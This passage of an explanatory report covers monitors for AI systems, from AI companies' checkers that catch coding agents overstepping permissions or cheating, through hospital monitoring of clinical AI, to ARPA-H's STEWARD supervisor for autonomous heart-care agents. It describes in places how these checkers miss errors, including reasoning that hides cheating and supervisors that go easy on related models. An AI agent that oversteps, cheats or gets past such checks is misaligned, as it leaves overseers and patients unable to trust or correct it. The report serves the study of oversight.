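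This seems to conflict with Anthropic's decision to hide the agent's explanations from its action checker. When Anthropic tried including the agent's messages and the results of its commands, the checker did worse at catching overstepping. But the two checkers look for different problems. An agent's reasoning may reveal that it is cheating, while the user's own messages are the best evidence of what the user has permitted. Anthropic regards the two kinds of monitoring as complementary.

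Guan, Wang and colleagues used only OpenAI models as checkers, which may work better on the reasoning of other OpenAI models. Detection was generally poor when the checker had only actions or a short chain of thought to work from. The researchers warn that changes in training could make the written reasoning less informative. A company that relies on a weak checker would therefore have to keep measuring whether the reasoning still reveals what the agent is doing.

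### Where the companies' checkers fall short

Checkers are much less useful when nobody can easily establish the right answer. AI companies would like models to help judge safety research. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can choose the better of two research proposals. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals, and experienced safety researchers scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The test includes only 92 pairs of proposals, for which the researchers were confident and the scores differed by at least two points.

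The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers on 60% of the pairs (guessing would give 50%). Baig and colleagues estimate that another researcher would have agreed on 77%. With so few pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about ten percentage points either way, so the test can't rank the models reliably. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were among the best models at general agent tasks, scored near chance.

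Models that were good at general tasks were therefore not clearly good at judging research proposals, although the same companies' models are already useful for reviewing code. A reviewer can test a program by running it, but may have to wait years to learn whether a research proposal was good.

An outside review also provides some evidence that published accounts can make a company's monitoring look better than it is. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models and their risks, reviewed Anthropic's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment, meaning the pursuit of aims their developers did not intend. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) thought the claim was probably right, mainly because the models' abilities were still limited. They gave less credit to Anthropic's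 safeguards. Examples that Anthropic left out of its public report led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it, but METR reports that Anthropic made no redactions and that the conclusions did not change. The reviewers relied entirely on Anthropic's internal report and described their work as relatively lightweight. They did not themselves measure the error rates of Anthropic's checkers.

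## Why hospitals seldom run a checker beside the AI tools they buy

Many hospitals do some monitoring of their AI tools, measuring how well the tools work once they are in use. For example, a senior doctor might review a hundred cases a year. A hospital can also monitor a tool with a checker model, but few appear to have one, and it requires more data and expertise.

### How much monitoring takes place

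*Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) states that only 9% of AI healthcare tools registered with the FDA include a plan for surveillance after deployment. It cites a 2024 review of the FDA's public approval summaries for 692 AI devices, which found that 62 summaries (9.0%) contained a prospective study for post-market surveillance, a narrower category than a plan. The true share with a plan could be higher, because a manufacturer may have one that its summary leaves out. The review also covers manufacturers' documents, some from the 1990s, so it doesn't measure what hospitals do.

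Hospitals themselves report much more activity. A *Health Affairs* study of a 2023 survey, described by MedTech Dive, found that about 65% of US hospitals used AI or other predictive models within their electronic health records, and 61% of those users evaluated the models. By 2024, 71% of hospitals used predictive AI, according to ASTP, the US health department's technology office. ASTP figures reported by Healthcare Dive show that 82% of those users evaluated their AI for accuracy, 74% checked it for bias, and 79% (about 56% of all hospitals) did some evaluation or monitoring after putting it into use.

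The 9% and the 79% measure different things, so they don't conflict. But 79% is a generous figure because it includes evaluation of any kind, and the American Hospital Association's *4 Actions to Close Hospitals’ Predictive AI Gap* notes that the depth of evaluation varies. The abstract for an AMIA conference panel, *Scaling AI Monitoring in Clinical Care*, states that few health systems have robust processes for continuous monitoring. The surveys also cover models in health records, such as those that predict readmission, while researchers have built many of their checkers for tools that read images.

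Published accounts of AI deployments rarely mention continuing oversight. In *AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight*, Yesil (2026) describes a review of 12 studies but does not name it. Nearly all the projects had involved doctors in development and testing, but none reported a formal way for clinicians to oversee the tool after deployment. Some hospitals may have had one without reporting it, so the review does not fully support Yesil's title.

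None of these figures counts checker models separately, but such models must be rarer than monitoring in general, and are probably much rarer. Fang and colleagues, who developed the five-network ensemble for brain bleeds, write that most monitoring of radiology AI still relies on people reviewing a small number of hand-labelled cases afterwards.

Large organisations can do more. Radiology Partners uses language models to monitor all its AI tools, and Stanford Health Care has a monitoring system in active use. *Monitoring Deployed AI Systems in Health Care* (Keyes, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes Stanford's system, which checks whether the software is running properly, whether it performs well, and what effect it has. The hospital commits in advance to specific actions if a tool stops behaving as intended, which may include changing or withdrawing it.

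### Closed products and missing answers

Most hospitals buy their predictive tools, and 79% of those in the 2023 survey had some from the company that supplies their health records software. These products are usually black boxes. Fang and colleagues report that nearly all methods for estimating a model's confidence in real time need its training data, weights or intermediate outputs. A closed product mainly rules out the checkers that need the least computation, such as probes of the model's internal activity. The five-network ensemble and the comparison with radiologists' reports both still work on a black box.

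The shortage of labelled data affects more designs. The brain-bleed ensemble needed several thousand labelled head scans to approach its best performance, and those scans would not help check a detector of lung clots. The experiment is good evidence of the obstacle for one condition, but it is less certain how many scans other conditions would need.

Even after a checker is built, the hospital needs correct answers to tell whether its flags are right. Dolin and colleagues say these answers are often delayed, costly or entirely unavailable. If a model predicts readmission within 90 days, for instance, nobody can score today's predictions for three months. Treatment can also hide the answer. When a sepsis alert leads a doctor to give antibiotics early and the patient never develops sepsis, the alert looks like a false positive.

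Rare conditions make this harder. Suppose a bleed detector is meant to find 90% of bleeds but now finds only 80%. By a standard sample-size formula, a hospital needs about 70 patients with confirmed bleeds to have an 80% chance of noticing the drop, if it accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm. If 5% of scans show a bleed, the hospital has to establish the correct diagnosis for about 1,400 scans to find those patients.

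Hospitals can use substitutes for the correct answer, such as billing codes, laboratory results or readmission within 30 days instead of 90. Dolin and colleagues warn that these substitutes can be inaccurate and may become less reliable over time. *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI*, a 2026 review of earlier reviews, concludes that researchers still need to work out how to audit a model when correct answers are scarce or arrive late.

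### Staff, money and attention

The evidence on cost is indirect. The Association of Health Care Journalists' *Hospitals don't always test AI for accuracy and bias, study says* (2025) reports that, in the 2023 survey, hospitals were more likely to evaluate models on their own data if they had high operating margins, belonged to a multi-hospital system or had developed models themselves. This pattern would fit the explanation that monitoring is too expensive or too technical for many hospitals. But the researchers did not measure why hospitals skipped evaluation. They suggested possible reasons, including cost, a lack of technical skill, underestimating the potential harm and believing that nobody requires it.

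Much of the work of checking an AI tool is hard to automate. To find out whether a tool benefits patients, staff have to link its predictions to those patients' later outcomes, which the Institute for Healthcare Improvement calls resource-intensive but the best test of a tool's value. Staff also have to repeat the work when the tool changes. Stanford Medicine (2025), reporting on a meeting of experts on medical AI, notes that developers can update a sepsis model weekly and a generative model daily. Staff would have to measure the checker again after each update, too.

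An automated audit costs very little to run, while every extra commercial detector adds a fee per image. The hospital also has to pay staff to set up the checker, review its flags and investigate any decline in performance, which is likely to be the larger expense for a small hospital.

Lack of payment is a plausible reason that hospitals don't monitor their AI tools. The paper on the 2023 survey lists the absence of financial incentives among possible reasons, but gives no evidence that payment would change hospitals' behaviour. Clinical trials provide related evidence. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, could link only 34 of the 1,357 devices to a registered prospective trial, and blames misaligned financial incentives among other barriers. If companies gain little from testing a product before sale, they may also gain little from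 testing it afterwards, but Lunde's figures cover only trials.

Alert fatigue, the tendency to ignore warnings after too many false ones, is another common concern. A checker's false alarms can easily outnumber its correct flags when the primary model is seldom wrong. Only four of the 50 studies covered by *Performance of predictive AI-based clinical decision support systems across clinical domains* reported how often clinicians overrode the AI's alerts, with rates from 12% to 38%. These alerts came from primary models rather than checkers. Some of the overridden alerts were probably false, so the rates do not measure fatigue.

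Stronger evidence comes from outside medicine, in Anthropic's test of people approving a coding agent's actions. They let more dangerous commands through as a session went on. Doctors reviewing a checker's flags might tire similarly, though they have more at stake than paid testers. *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI* recommends that researchers measure alert fatigue alongside accuracy, which few studies of checkers have done.

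### Liability and vendors' incentives

*Beyond the algorithm* (Agyei, 2026) argues that nobody is clearly responsible for some parts of clinical AI, including monitoring and correction. It calls this an "accountability vacuum", meaning a failure to assign duties or carry them out, not an absence of law. Its examples include IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments, and a risk algorithm that disadvantaged Black patients because it relied on healthcare costs. The American Medical Association has tried to divide the duties more clearly in an issue brief that gives separate responsibilities to physicians, developers and healthcare organisations (Vaidya, 2026, *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI*).

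A checker could make a hospital's legal position worse. Suppose the checker flags a scan on which the detector found no bleed, the radiologist dismisses the flag, and the patient does have a bleed. The patient's lawyer can then point to the recorded warning. Without the checker that record would not exist, so a cautious hospital might prefer not to run one.

But going without a checker also carries legal risks. Yesil warns that hospitals could bear full liability if an unmonitored tool fails. Both arguments rest on guesses about what courts would decide, and it is unclear whether either has changed what hospitals do.

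Vendors have a reason not to expose faults in their own products, and some evidence suggests that their figures need independent checking. A 2021 study found that the Epic Sepsis Model, sold by a large supplier of health record software, predicted sepsis substantially less accurately than Epic had reported. Such a gap can arise when a hospital's patients differ from those in the developer's test, so it does not prove that the vendor hid anything.

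Paragon Health Institute's *Targeted Postmarket Surveillance* takes a more favourable view of vendors' incentives, arguing that manufacturers want to avoid lawsuits and damage to their reputation, and that the law protects them less for complex AI than for other devices. Under the learned intermediary rule, a manufacturer can escape some responsibility if it disclosed a device's risks and a doctor then chose to use it. Paragon reasons that the rule would not cover AI so opaque that the doctor couldn't assess its risks. If so, vendors have a stronger legal reason to monitor opaque products. Aidoc's website does summarise a study of drift in a lung-clot detector, so at least one vendor sees some value in publicising this kind of work, though it is unclear how many would also publish bad results.

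### Whether a checker is a medical device

A company may need the FDA's permission to sell a checker. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some software that supports doctors' decisions from regulation as a medical device, but not software that analyses medical images. The brain-bleed ensemble analyses CT scans, so a commercial version would probably count as a device. A program that compares last month's reports with a detector's results looks more like quality control, so its developer could more easily argue that it isn't a device.

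The uncertainty could discourage companies from developing real-time checkers, though this argument isn't backed by measurements of how many products it has delayed. The US programme for a supervisor of autonomous heart-care agents includes FDA qualification, which may show developers one way to deal with the uncertainty.

### What the law requires

US and European law puts most duties on manufacturers and concentrates on harm that has already happened.

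| Law | Main duty | In force |
|---|---|---|
| US medical device reporting rules | Manufacturers and hospitals report deaths and serious injuries that a device may have caused | Since the 1990s |
| Section 522 of the US Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act | A manufacturer collects data on certain marketed devices if the FDA orders it to | Since the 1990s |
| US rule on discrimination in healthcare (Section 1557) | Providers that receive federal money make reasonable efforts to find and reduce discrimination by decision tools | This duty took effect in May 2025 |
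| EU Medical Device Regulation | Manufacturers monitor their devices after sale and report serious incidents | Since May 2021 |
| EU AI Act, for AI in medical devices | Manufacturers monitor high-risk systems, and hospitals monitor their use | August 2027 in the original law |

None of the US rules obliges a hospital to keep measuring whether an AI tool is accurate. The discrimination rule comes closest, but a tool that is equally inaccurate for everyone could still comply with it. Section 522 lets the FDA order surveillance in selected cases, but Paragon reports that the agency considers its authority limited and lacks the resources to expand such surveillance much. Robert Califf, a former FDA commissioner, has said that the agency alone cannot oversee AI after deployment. President Trump also rescinded the previous administration's executive order on AI, and the Association of Health Care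 Journalists reports that this halted key safety and transparency requirements for developers.

The EU's AI Act goes further by giving duties to organisations that use high-risk AI. According to the Norwegian Directorate of Health, the Act will require continuous monitoring and the reporting of serious incidents. Article 26 will require hospitals to monitor a system according to the manufacturer's instructions, so the monitoring they must do will depend largely on those instructions. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing the rules for AI in medical devices to as late as August 2028. Hospitals do not yet have to comply under either the original or the proposed date.

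None of these laws requires a checker model. The Norwegian guidance recommends measures such as watching for changes in the input data, testing new versions on a fixed set of cases and recording where predictions differ from what happened to patients. A hospital can do all of this with ordinary software and staff.

### What error reports can and cannot reveal

US regulation relies heavily on reports of harm, which the FDA collects in a public database called MAUDE. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* examined reports on AI devices that the agency authorised from 2010 to 2023. Much of the information was missing, and what remained was often inaccurate, vague or misleading. The reports also left out some of the most significant risks of AI, such as training data that did not represent the patients hospitals used the device on.

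*Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* found that only 5.2% of the AI devices cleared up to July 2023 had reported adverse events, and 5.8% had been recalled. Both rates were lower than for comparable devices without AI. AI devices may be safer, but their errors are also harder to recognise as device failures. Staff can see when a pump breaks, but if an AI detector and the radiologist both miss a bleed, the hospital may never discover the error, or may treat it as the radiologist's mistake.

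Reporting networks outside the FDA may collect some of the milder cases. Taylor (2026), in *ECRI expands reporting network to AI errors*, reports that ECRI, a US patient-safety organisation, opened its network to AI-related problems in August 2026. Healthcare providers can use it to report risks as well as errors, but someone has to notice the problem first. A checker could help by flagging doubtful outputs for staff to investigate, including ones that harmed nobody.

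*A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* recommends improving MAUDE and developing surveillance that does not depend on reports of individual events. The main monitoring proposals are for this kind of surveillance.

### Three proposals for more monitoring

Fang and colleagues urge policymakers to treat continuous monitoring as a core part of using AI in healthcare, and to consider requiring vendors to provide it. Vendors are well placed to build checkers because they can use training data and internal scores that their customers never see, and can spread the cost across many hospitals.

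The drawback is that each vendor would check its own product. A checker trained on the same data as the primary model could share many of its errors, and the vendor would have a commercial reason to set a high threshold for flags. The vendor also lacks the local reports and outcomes needed to tell whether a tool works at a particular hospital. Professional accreditation could fill part of this gap. The American College of Radiology, for example, could accredit only departments that compare their AI tools' outputs with local results and act on what they find.

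Paragon Health Institute, a US policy organisation, wants a narrower and voluntary system. It would add surveillance only where the same input to a device can produce different outputs and an error could seriously harm a patient. It considers existing safety procedures enough for other devices.

The proposal includes two kinds of check. For devices that change their behaviour as they analyse new data, repeating the manufacturer's original test cases could show whether their answers remain acceptable. These tests would become less frequent for devices that prove stable. For devices whose outputs vary by design, such as generative AI, health systems would collect errors and safety events during use. A shared registry would compare totals across hospitals without revealing patients' records.

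Paragon's definition of unpredictability leaves out consistent errors, which are an important kind of fault. In the study of 37 radiology practices, false positives were much more common on Philips scanners. A fixed detector that misread those scans in the same way every time would be predictable, so it would apparently fall outside the targeted group. Rerunning the original test cases would not reveal the fault, because the tool would give the same answers as before. Paragon allows hospitals to add their own data, which could expose the fault if they chose the right cases.

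Dolin and colleagues focus on how to decide that a tool has got worse. They object that monitoring is often manual and sporadic, and propose replacing it with statistical tests that have known error rates. Let *M*₀ be the tool's performance before deployment, *M*₁ its performance now, and *τ* the largest decline that the hospital will accept. The test starts from the assumption that

*M*₀ − *M*₁ ≤ *τ*

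and raises an alarm only if the data would be very unlikely under that assumption. A hospital can set the risk of a false alarm at 5%, for example, and calculate how many cases it needs to detect a decline of a given size.

To collect fewer labels (correct answers), the hospital first tests whether its data has changed, for example through a shift towards older patients. This test needs no labels. If the change is significant, the hospital collects labels and tests whether accuracy has fallen. If accuracy has fallen, the hospital runs a further analysis to look for the patients most affected.

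Starting with the unlabelled data has a weakness, because a test of the inputs alone would miss what Dolin and colleagues call concept drift, in which the inputs look the same but their relationship to the outcome changes. For instance, a new treatment might reduce the risk for patients with certain laboratory results while the model continues to rate them as high risk. A hospital would therefore still need to label some cases regularly.

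The hospital can choose those cases efficiently by first labelling the ones on which several models disagree. An ensemble like the one for brain bleeds could identify them. Because they are not a random sample, the hospital would need a test designed for this kind of selection, and Dolin and colleagues cite methods that keep the error rates valid.

One proposed test looks for changes in accuracy that don't show up in the average. If accuracy rises by 2 percentage points for 90% of patients and falls by 18 for the remaining 10%, the overall figure stays the same. The test can detect this shift because it uses each patient's characteristics along with whether the prediction was right.

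Dolin and colleagues exclude generative models from their framework and list gradual declines, data with many variables and the identification of affected groups as open problems. The tests also measure a tool's overall performance, so only a real-time checker can warn a doctor about the patient they are treating now.

The three proposals are partly compatible. A vendor could supply the software, hospitals could share results through Paragon's registry, and Dolin and colleagues' tests could determine when a difference between hospitals deserves investigation. The proposals differ mainly on how broad monitoring should be and whether the law should require it. Fang and colleagues favour broad monitoring and are open to legal requirements, while Paragon fears that the cost would slow adoption and give rich health systems a further advantage. That concern has some basis, since hospitals with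 high margins already evaluate their tools more often.

### When a checker is not worth its cost

A checker has large fixed costs, while its benefit grows with the number of cases it checks. The number of errors it prevents in a year is

*N* · *e* · *s* · *u*,

where *N* is the number of outputs, *e* the primary model's error rate, *s* the checker's sensitivity and *u* the share of flagged errors that doctors would otherwise have missed.

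If a detector is wrong on 5% of scans, a checker flags a quarter of those errors, and radiologists would have found 80% of the flagged errors themselves, then the checker flags one error they would have missed in every 400 scans. Labelling 5,000 scans to train the checker would take about 167 hours at two minutes each.

| Scans per year | Detector errors | Errors flagged | Errors prevented | Labelling time per error prevented in the first year |
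|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 100 | 25 | 5 | 33 hours |
| 200,000 | 10,000 | 2,500 | 500 | 20 minutes |

The small hospital could probably help more patients by spending those 33 hours on something else, such as having a second radiologist read difficult scans. For the large network, the same checker looks well worth the effort, although both institutions would also have to pay for equipment and reviewing false alarms. A small hospital could still benefit from a checker that a vendor or a larger network had already trained.

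The consequences of errors matter as much as their number. A missed bleed can be fatal, but an error in a scheduling model may only lengthen a queue. Paragon's argument for leaving low-risk tools to existing safety procedures is persuasive for tools like the scheduling model. It is also stronger where a doctor already examines every output closely, because *u* is then small. Fang and colleagues report that many clinicians have to do this. But doctors may come to rely on the tool and read its outputs less carefully. *u* would then rise, and a checker that was not worth buying at first might become worth buying.

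Sometimes a hospital would do better to stop using the tool than to add a checker. Only three of the 1,357 devices in Lunde's study had a trial that measured outcomes such as deaths, illness or readmissions. A checker can reduce a tool's errors without making the tool useful, so a hospital that does not know whether a tool helps its patients might first spend its money on finding out.

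## A supervisor for autonomous heart-care agents

In most hospitals, a doctor looks at an AI tool's output before acting on it, so a checker would be an extra safeguard. The US government's Advanced Research Projects Agency for Health (ARPA-H) is funding a checker that would take over much of the doctor's role in approving outputs. Its programme, ADVOCATE, pays for AI agents that treat people with heart failure between appointments, and for a separate agent that supervises the AI agents. ARPA-H named the teams in September 2026. The programme will cost up to $62.7 million and has no results yet.

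In its call for proposals, *Innovative Solutions Opening for Agentic AI-Enabled Cardiovascular Care Transformation (ADVOCATE)* (2026), ARPA-H states that the supervisor's main purpose is to "get past the current paradigm" in which clinicians review and approve a model's outputs before treatment changes. The agency told applicants in its *ADVOCATE Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* that it prefers more automation for both kinds of agent.

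ARPA-H's main argument for autonomy is the shortage of specialists. *Atman Health Receives ARPA-H Award to Build Agentic AI for Cardiovascular Care* (Hodson, 2026) cites an analysis that found no practising cardiologist in 1,454 of 3,143 US counties. Heart failure also takes many appointments to treat well. Patients need four classes of drug, which doctors introduce and increase over months, checking kidney function, other blood results and blood pressure at each step. In large patient registries, only about 1% of eligible patients were taking the target doses of at least three of the four classes. But a single wrong change to the treatment can send a patient to an emergency department with high potassium, kidney damage or a disturbed heart rhythm.

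Under ADVOCATE, a doctor would prescribe an agent to a patient. The agent would talk with the patient, read health records and data from devices such as blood pressure cuffs, and change some prescriptions by itself. Three companies, Atman Health, Tempus AI and UpDoc, are building competing versions. UpDoc's award alone is worth up to $9.2 million, according to *ARPA-H Awards UpDoc Up to $9.2M to Lead ADVOCATE Autonomous Clinical AI* (Pennic, 2026). These agents are the primary models, and the supervisor checks them.

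### What the supervisor must do

The supervisor receives the patient's messages and data as well as the treatment agent's outputs. It has to estimate how accurate each output is, how uncertain the agent's reasoning is, how urgent the patient's condition is, and how much harm could come from acting or from doing nothing. It then lets the action proceed or sends it to a clinician. The harm from doing nothing matters because most patients with heart failure get too little medication. A supervisor that only looked for dangerous increases would never flag an agent that left every dose too low.

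The supervisor also monitors the agent for a general decline in its reasoning. If it detects one, it triggers a hard stop and the agent switches to a safe mode. ARPA-H wants the teams to agree on an open-source protocol through which the supervisor can change the agent's settings or control it directly.

A hard stop is only safe if something else can take over. The Boeing 777 has a second, simpler flight controller for this purpose. When a patient's agent stops, only the clinical team can take over, and the programme exists because clinicians are in short supply. A health system would need enough staff to cope if the supervisor stopped the agent for all its patients at once.

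Only one team, at Stanford University, is building a supervisor. The team received $14.9 million and calls its system STEWARD, according to Vuong (2026) in *Project seeks to create oversight for AI use in healthcare*. One of its three leaders, the radiology professor Akshay Chaudhari, also helped develop the five-network ensemble that checks brain-bleed detectors, according to Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI.

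People in the programme disagree about whether the supervisor will be harder to develop than the treatment agents. Haider Warraich, the cardiologist who manages ADVOCATE, expects it to be harder, according to Fierce Healthcare's *The Trump administration is creating clinical AI agents*. Chaudhari told Vuong that the developers of the treatment agents have the harder job, because it is usually easier to be a critic than an artist. His colleague Euan Ashley explained that several treatments may be acceptable for the same patient, so STEWARD concentrates on detecting the smaller number of wrong ones.

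Chaudhari is probably right about doses that break a known limit, but he may be too optimistic about subtler mistakes, such as raising a frail patient's dose too soon. The supervisor would have to assess the patient about as well as a good cardiologist would to recognise such a mistake.

### The numerical targets

ARPA-H set targets for two 12-month development phases. The figures below are from the January 2026 call for proposals. The current targets may differ because the agency later issued a second amendment, which EverGlade's *ARPA-H’s ADVOCATE Program* describes.

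| Supervisor's task | First phase | Second phase |
|---|---|---|
| Judge the treatment agent's accuracy | Over 85% | Over 95% |
| Recognise high-quality treatment recommendations | Over 85% | Over 95% |
| Measure how often the agent invents information | Over 85% | Over 95% |
| Determine how uncertain the agent's conclusions are | Over 85% | Over 95% |
| Determine the patient's urgency and the risk of the intervention | Over 90% | Over 97% |
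| Judge whether the agent gives tasks to the right staff | Over 90% | Over 97% |
| Respond to a query | Under 3 seconds | Under 1 second |
| Clinicians' rating of the app (0–100) | Over 80 | Over 90 |
| Quality of summaries for the clinical team (0–100) | Over 80 | Over 95 |

The table in the call does not define the percentages. If "over 95%" means overall agreement with the right answer, a useless supervisor could pass. The treatment agents have their own target of over 95% appropriate actions, so a supervisor that approved everything done by an agent meeting that target would be right more than 95% of the time.

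The target is much more demanding if it applies separately to errors and to correct actions. The treatment agents may make serious errors at a rate of up to 3% by the end of the second phase. Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 actions and 30 of them are serious errors. A supervisor with 95% sensitivity and a 5% false-alarm rate would flag 28 or 29 of the errors and 48 or 49 of the other actions. Clinicians would review about 77 actions instead of 1,000, and a little over a third of the flags would be correct.

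One or two of the 30 serious errors would go ahead unreviewed. With 100,000 patients and one proposed change per patient each month, about 1,800 serious errors a year would go ahead this way. Doctors may make or approve fewer or more serious errors in the same treatment, so the targets alone cannot show whether patients would be safer.

### One dose change in three stages

ARPA-H describes STEWARD as a pipeline of three stages, each using more computing power than the one before. The first filters out unusual cases, the second applies rules, and the third is an auditing agent that researches the recommendation in depth and gives a reason for its verdict on each claim.

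A 74-year-old woman with heart failure takes 25 mg of spironolactone a day. The drug protects the heart but raises potassium in the blood. The treatment agent proposes raising the dose to 50 mg because her potassium was normal five weeks ago. Last week, a doctor at another clinic prescribed trimethoprim, an antibiotic that also raises potassium. Together the two drugs could cause a fatal heart rhythm.

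1. **The outlier filter** compares the patient and the recommendation with data from clinical trials, or with past decisions and guidelines if there are no trial data. A dose of 500 mg would stand out. An increase to 50 mg is ordinary, so it passes.
2. **The rules** check the facts behind the recommendation, including her medical history, the dose and drug interactions. If trimethoprim is on her medication list, a rule should flag it. If it appears only in a letter from the other clinic, the rules may find nothing wrong.
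3. **The auditing agent** examines the reasoning. It could find the letter, notice that the potassium result is older than the antibiotic, and reject the claim that her potassium is normal. A clinician would then order a new blood test before anyone raised the dose.

The third stage helps this patient only if her case reaches it, and ARPA-H's announcement does not specify which cases move on. If STEWARD passes on only the cases that an earlier stage has flagged, as AI companies' two-stage checkers do, the faulty proposal would pass the first two stages and reach the patient without being checked by the third.

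Sending every dose change to the auditing agent would be safer, but it would make it hard to respond in under one second, because searching a long record and the medical literature normally takes much longer. Heart-failure doses rarely need to change within seconds, so ARPA-H could reasonably allow more time for them. An urgent question about chest pain would need a faster route.

The first stage could also raise false alarms about good treatment. Where STEWARD relies on past decisions, the low doses that nearly all patients have been getting will count as normal. An agent that correctly brought a patient up to the target doses of three or four drugs might then look unusual. Comparison with trials avoids this problem, but only for patients who resemble the trial participants.

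### Rules between the language model and the patient

UpDoc and Atman Health both build human-written rules into their treatment agents as safeguards. According to ARPA-H, UpDoc uses a language model to handle the conversation and a rule system built by clinicians to check every action the model proposes against approved protocols before the action goes ahead. This is close to the doer/checker arrangement in safety engineering.

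Atman Health limits its language model to reading records and talking to patients, while a separate engine makes the clinical decisions. Hodson reports that the engine contains more than 9,000 clinical criteria, 9,600 pairings of drugs with the conditions they treat, and 6,900 schedules for adjusting doses. The engine checks for reasons not to give a drug before proposing it, and records the logic, evidence and type of hazard for each recommendation. Atman's chief executive, Rahul Patel, argues that nobody should let a language model act alone on reasoning that people cannot examine.

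Such rules give the same answer every time for the same facts, and a cardiologist or regulator can read them. A learned supervisor offers neither guarantee, so its developers have to measure how often it fails. But Atman's rule engine gets some of its facts from the language model, so if the model misreads a potassium result, the engine will apply a correct rule to the wrong number.

| Fault in a proposed treatment | Rule system | Learned supervisor |
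|---|---|---|
| The dose exceeds a written limit | Catches it every time | Should catch it, but needs testing |
| The language model misread a blood result | Misses it if it uses the same reading | Can catch it by rereading the record |
| No rule covers a dangerous combination of circumstances | Misses it | May catch it |
| The patient takes a drug that nobody recorded | Misses it | Probably misses it |

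Rules that check actions may also miss harm caused by conversation. If an agent tells a breathless patient not to worry, there may be no proposed action to compare with a protocol. Atman has written more than 100 sets of rules for assessing symptoms, which should help when the language model recognises the symptom in the patient's words. STEWARD will see the patient's messages directly and could notice if the treatment agent misunderstood one.

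UpDoc already has a product with tight limits of this kind. It advises adults with type 2 diabetes by voice or text on adjusting their insulin. HLTH (2026), a health-technology outlet, reports that the FDA's clearance for it appeared in December 2025 and used a drug-dose calculator as the existing device for comparison. The regulatory consultancy Innolitics considers the product a narrow use with well-controlled risks. Three US health systems are introducing it, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Is Chronic Care Management Ready for Clinical AI Agents?*.

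This experience is useful but covers a much simpler task. Adjusting insulin depends mainly on blood sugar, while heart failure involves four classes of drug that affect blood pressure, potassium and the kidneys at once. The number of combinations grows quickly, and so does the chance that the rules omit one. It therefore makes sense to use a learned supervisor as well as rules, provided the two don't miss the same cases. But STEWARD's second stage and the companies' rules may draw on the same guidelines, in which case a gap in the guidelines would affect both.

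### How independent the supervisor will be

ARPA-H requires the supervisor and the treatment agents to be developed separately, both to avoid fitting the supervisor too closely to one agent and to reduce "AI sycophancy", which here means being too willing to agree. Health systems that test the agents could not bid to build them.

Separate teams can still produce models with similar weaknesses. ARPA-H excludes proposals to build a large general-purpose model from scratch, so both sides will start from existing ones. OpenAI is a partner of both UpDoc and Stanford. If both use OpenAI's models, the supervisor may be too lenient towards UpDoc's agent, since language models tend to accept wrong answers from related models. The teams will also use records from the same health systems to adapt their systems, and both kinds of agent will learn from feedback by clinicians there.

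The programme offers an unusually good chance to measure this problem. Evaluators could give STEWARD errors from all three treatment agents and compare how often it misses each agent's errors. If the companies use different underlying models, a higher miss rate for one agent would be a warning, although that agent's errors might simply be harder to detect.

According to Vuong, STEWARD's third stage will also help make the treatment agents more accurate over time. This feedback should reduce the errors that STEWARD can detect and leave the ones it can't, so the share it detects may fall, as it did for the simulated car's monitor. Evaluators would have to keep testing STEWARD on errors it had not helped to remove.

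### Qualification by the FDA

The treatment agents and the supervisor need different decisions from the FDA. A treatment agent is a medical device, and its developer needs authorisation to put it on the market. The supervisor has to qualify as a Medical Device Development Tool (MDDT), a status for tools that help assess other devices. ARPA-H believes qualification would allow the supervisor to become the industry's standard tool for monitoring generative and agentic AI. Chaudhari told Vuong that it would let STEWARD serve as a general framework for other monitoring systems.

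Qualification would give STEWARD a recognised role in monitoring clinical agents, which would remove some of the uncertainty about its legal status. Vendors and hospitals could then use an accepted tool instead of each having to justify a tool of its own.

Qualification may not settle the status of everything STEWARD does. Measuring an agent's error rate fits the idea of a tool for assessing devices, but holding back a dose change or stopping an agent directly affects a patient's treatment. In its call, ARPA-H asks for qualification and does not separately ask for market authorisation, so the FDA may still have to decide whether a supervisor with these powers is also a device.

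The supervisor's range of uses is another problem. Warraich told Fierce Healthcare that the FDA can't authorise "an AI doctor" but can authorise a technology that improves outcomes for patients with heart failure. The treatment agents therefore have a definite intended use, but the supervisor is supposed to work for any disease. Because the programme will validate it mainly on heart failure, good results would provide little evidence that it can supervise an agent that adjusts chemotherapy.

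ARPA-H also wants the supervisor to keep learning and adapt to new guidelines. Its error rates could change with each update, so a hospital would need to know which version the FDA had examined. If one supervisor became the standard, a type of error it missed would go unnoticed in every hospital that relied on it. ARPA-H strongly prefers the supervisor to be open source, which would let outside researchers look for such errors.

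### The evaluation and the trials

ARPA-H has hired the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory to evaluate the agents independently. The laboratory will run a two-month study nine months into the programme and another at 21 months, and will include unusual cases to test the agents' limits. If the schedule holds, the first study will start around the middle of 2027.

The first study will use synthetic patient data. The second will compare the treatment agents with cardiologists, and people will interact with the agents as real or simulated patients. ARPA-H will use the results to decide which teams continue. But Stanford has no competitor, so ARPA-H has no other funded supervisor to use if STEWARD falls short.

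The evaluators will need many errors to test the supervisor properly. Even if STEWARD caught every error, they would need 59 errors to show with 95% confidence that its catch rate is above 95%. An agent that makes serious errors in 3% of its actions would need about 2,000 actions to produce that many. Planting errors would be quicker, but planted errors may be easier to find than natural ones.

Trials in ordinary care come next. Kaiser Permanente plans to work across 21 medical centres and more than 260 clinics. It will begin in shadow mode, in which an agent makes recommendations that nobody acts on, and then run randomised trials. Duke University will test the agents in five health systems and at rural sites through a consortium. Duke University School of Medicine's *DCRI to Lead National Consortium to Advance Safe, Scalable AI* calls the consortium SYMPHONY.

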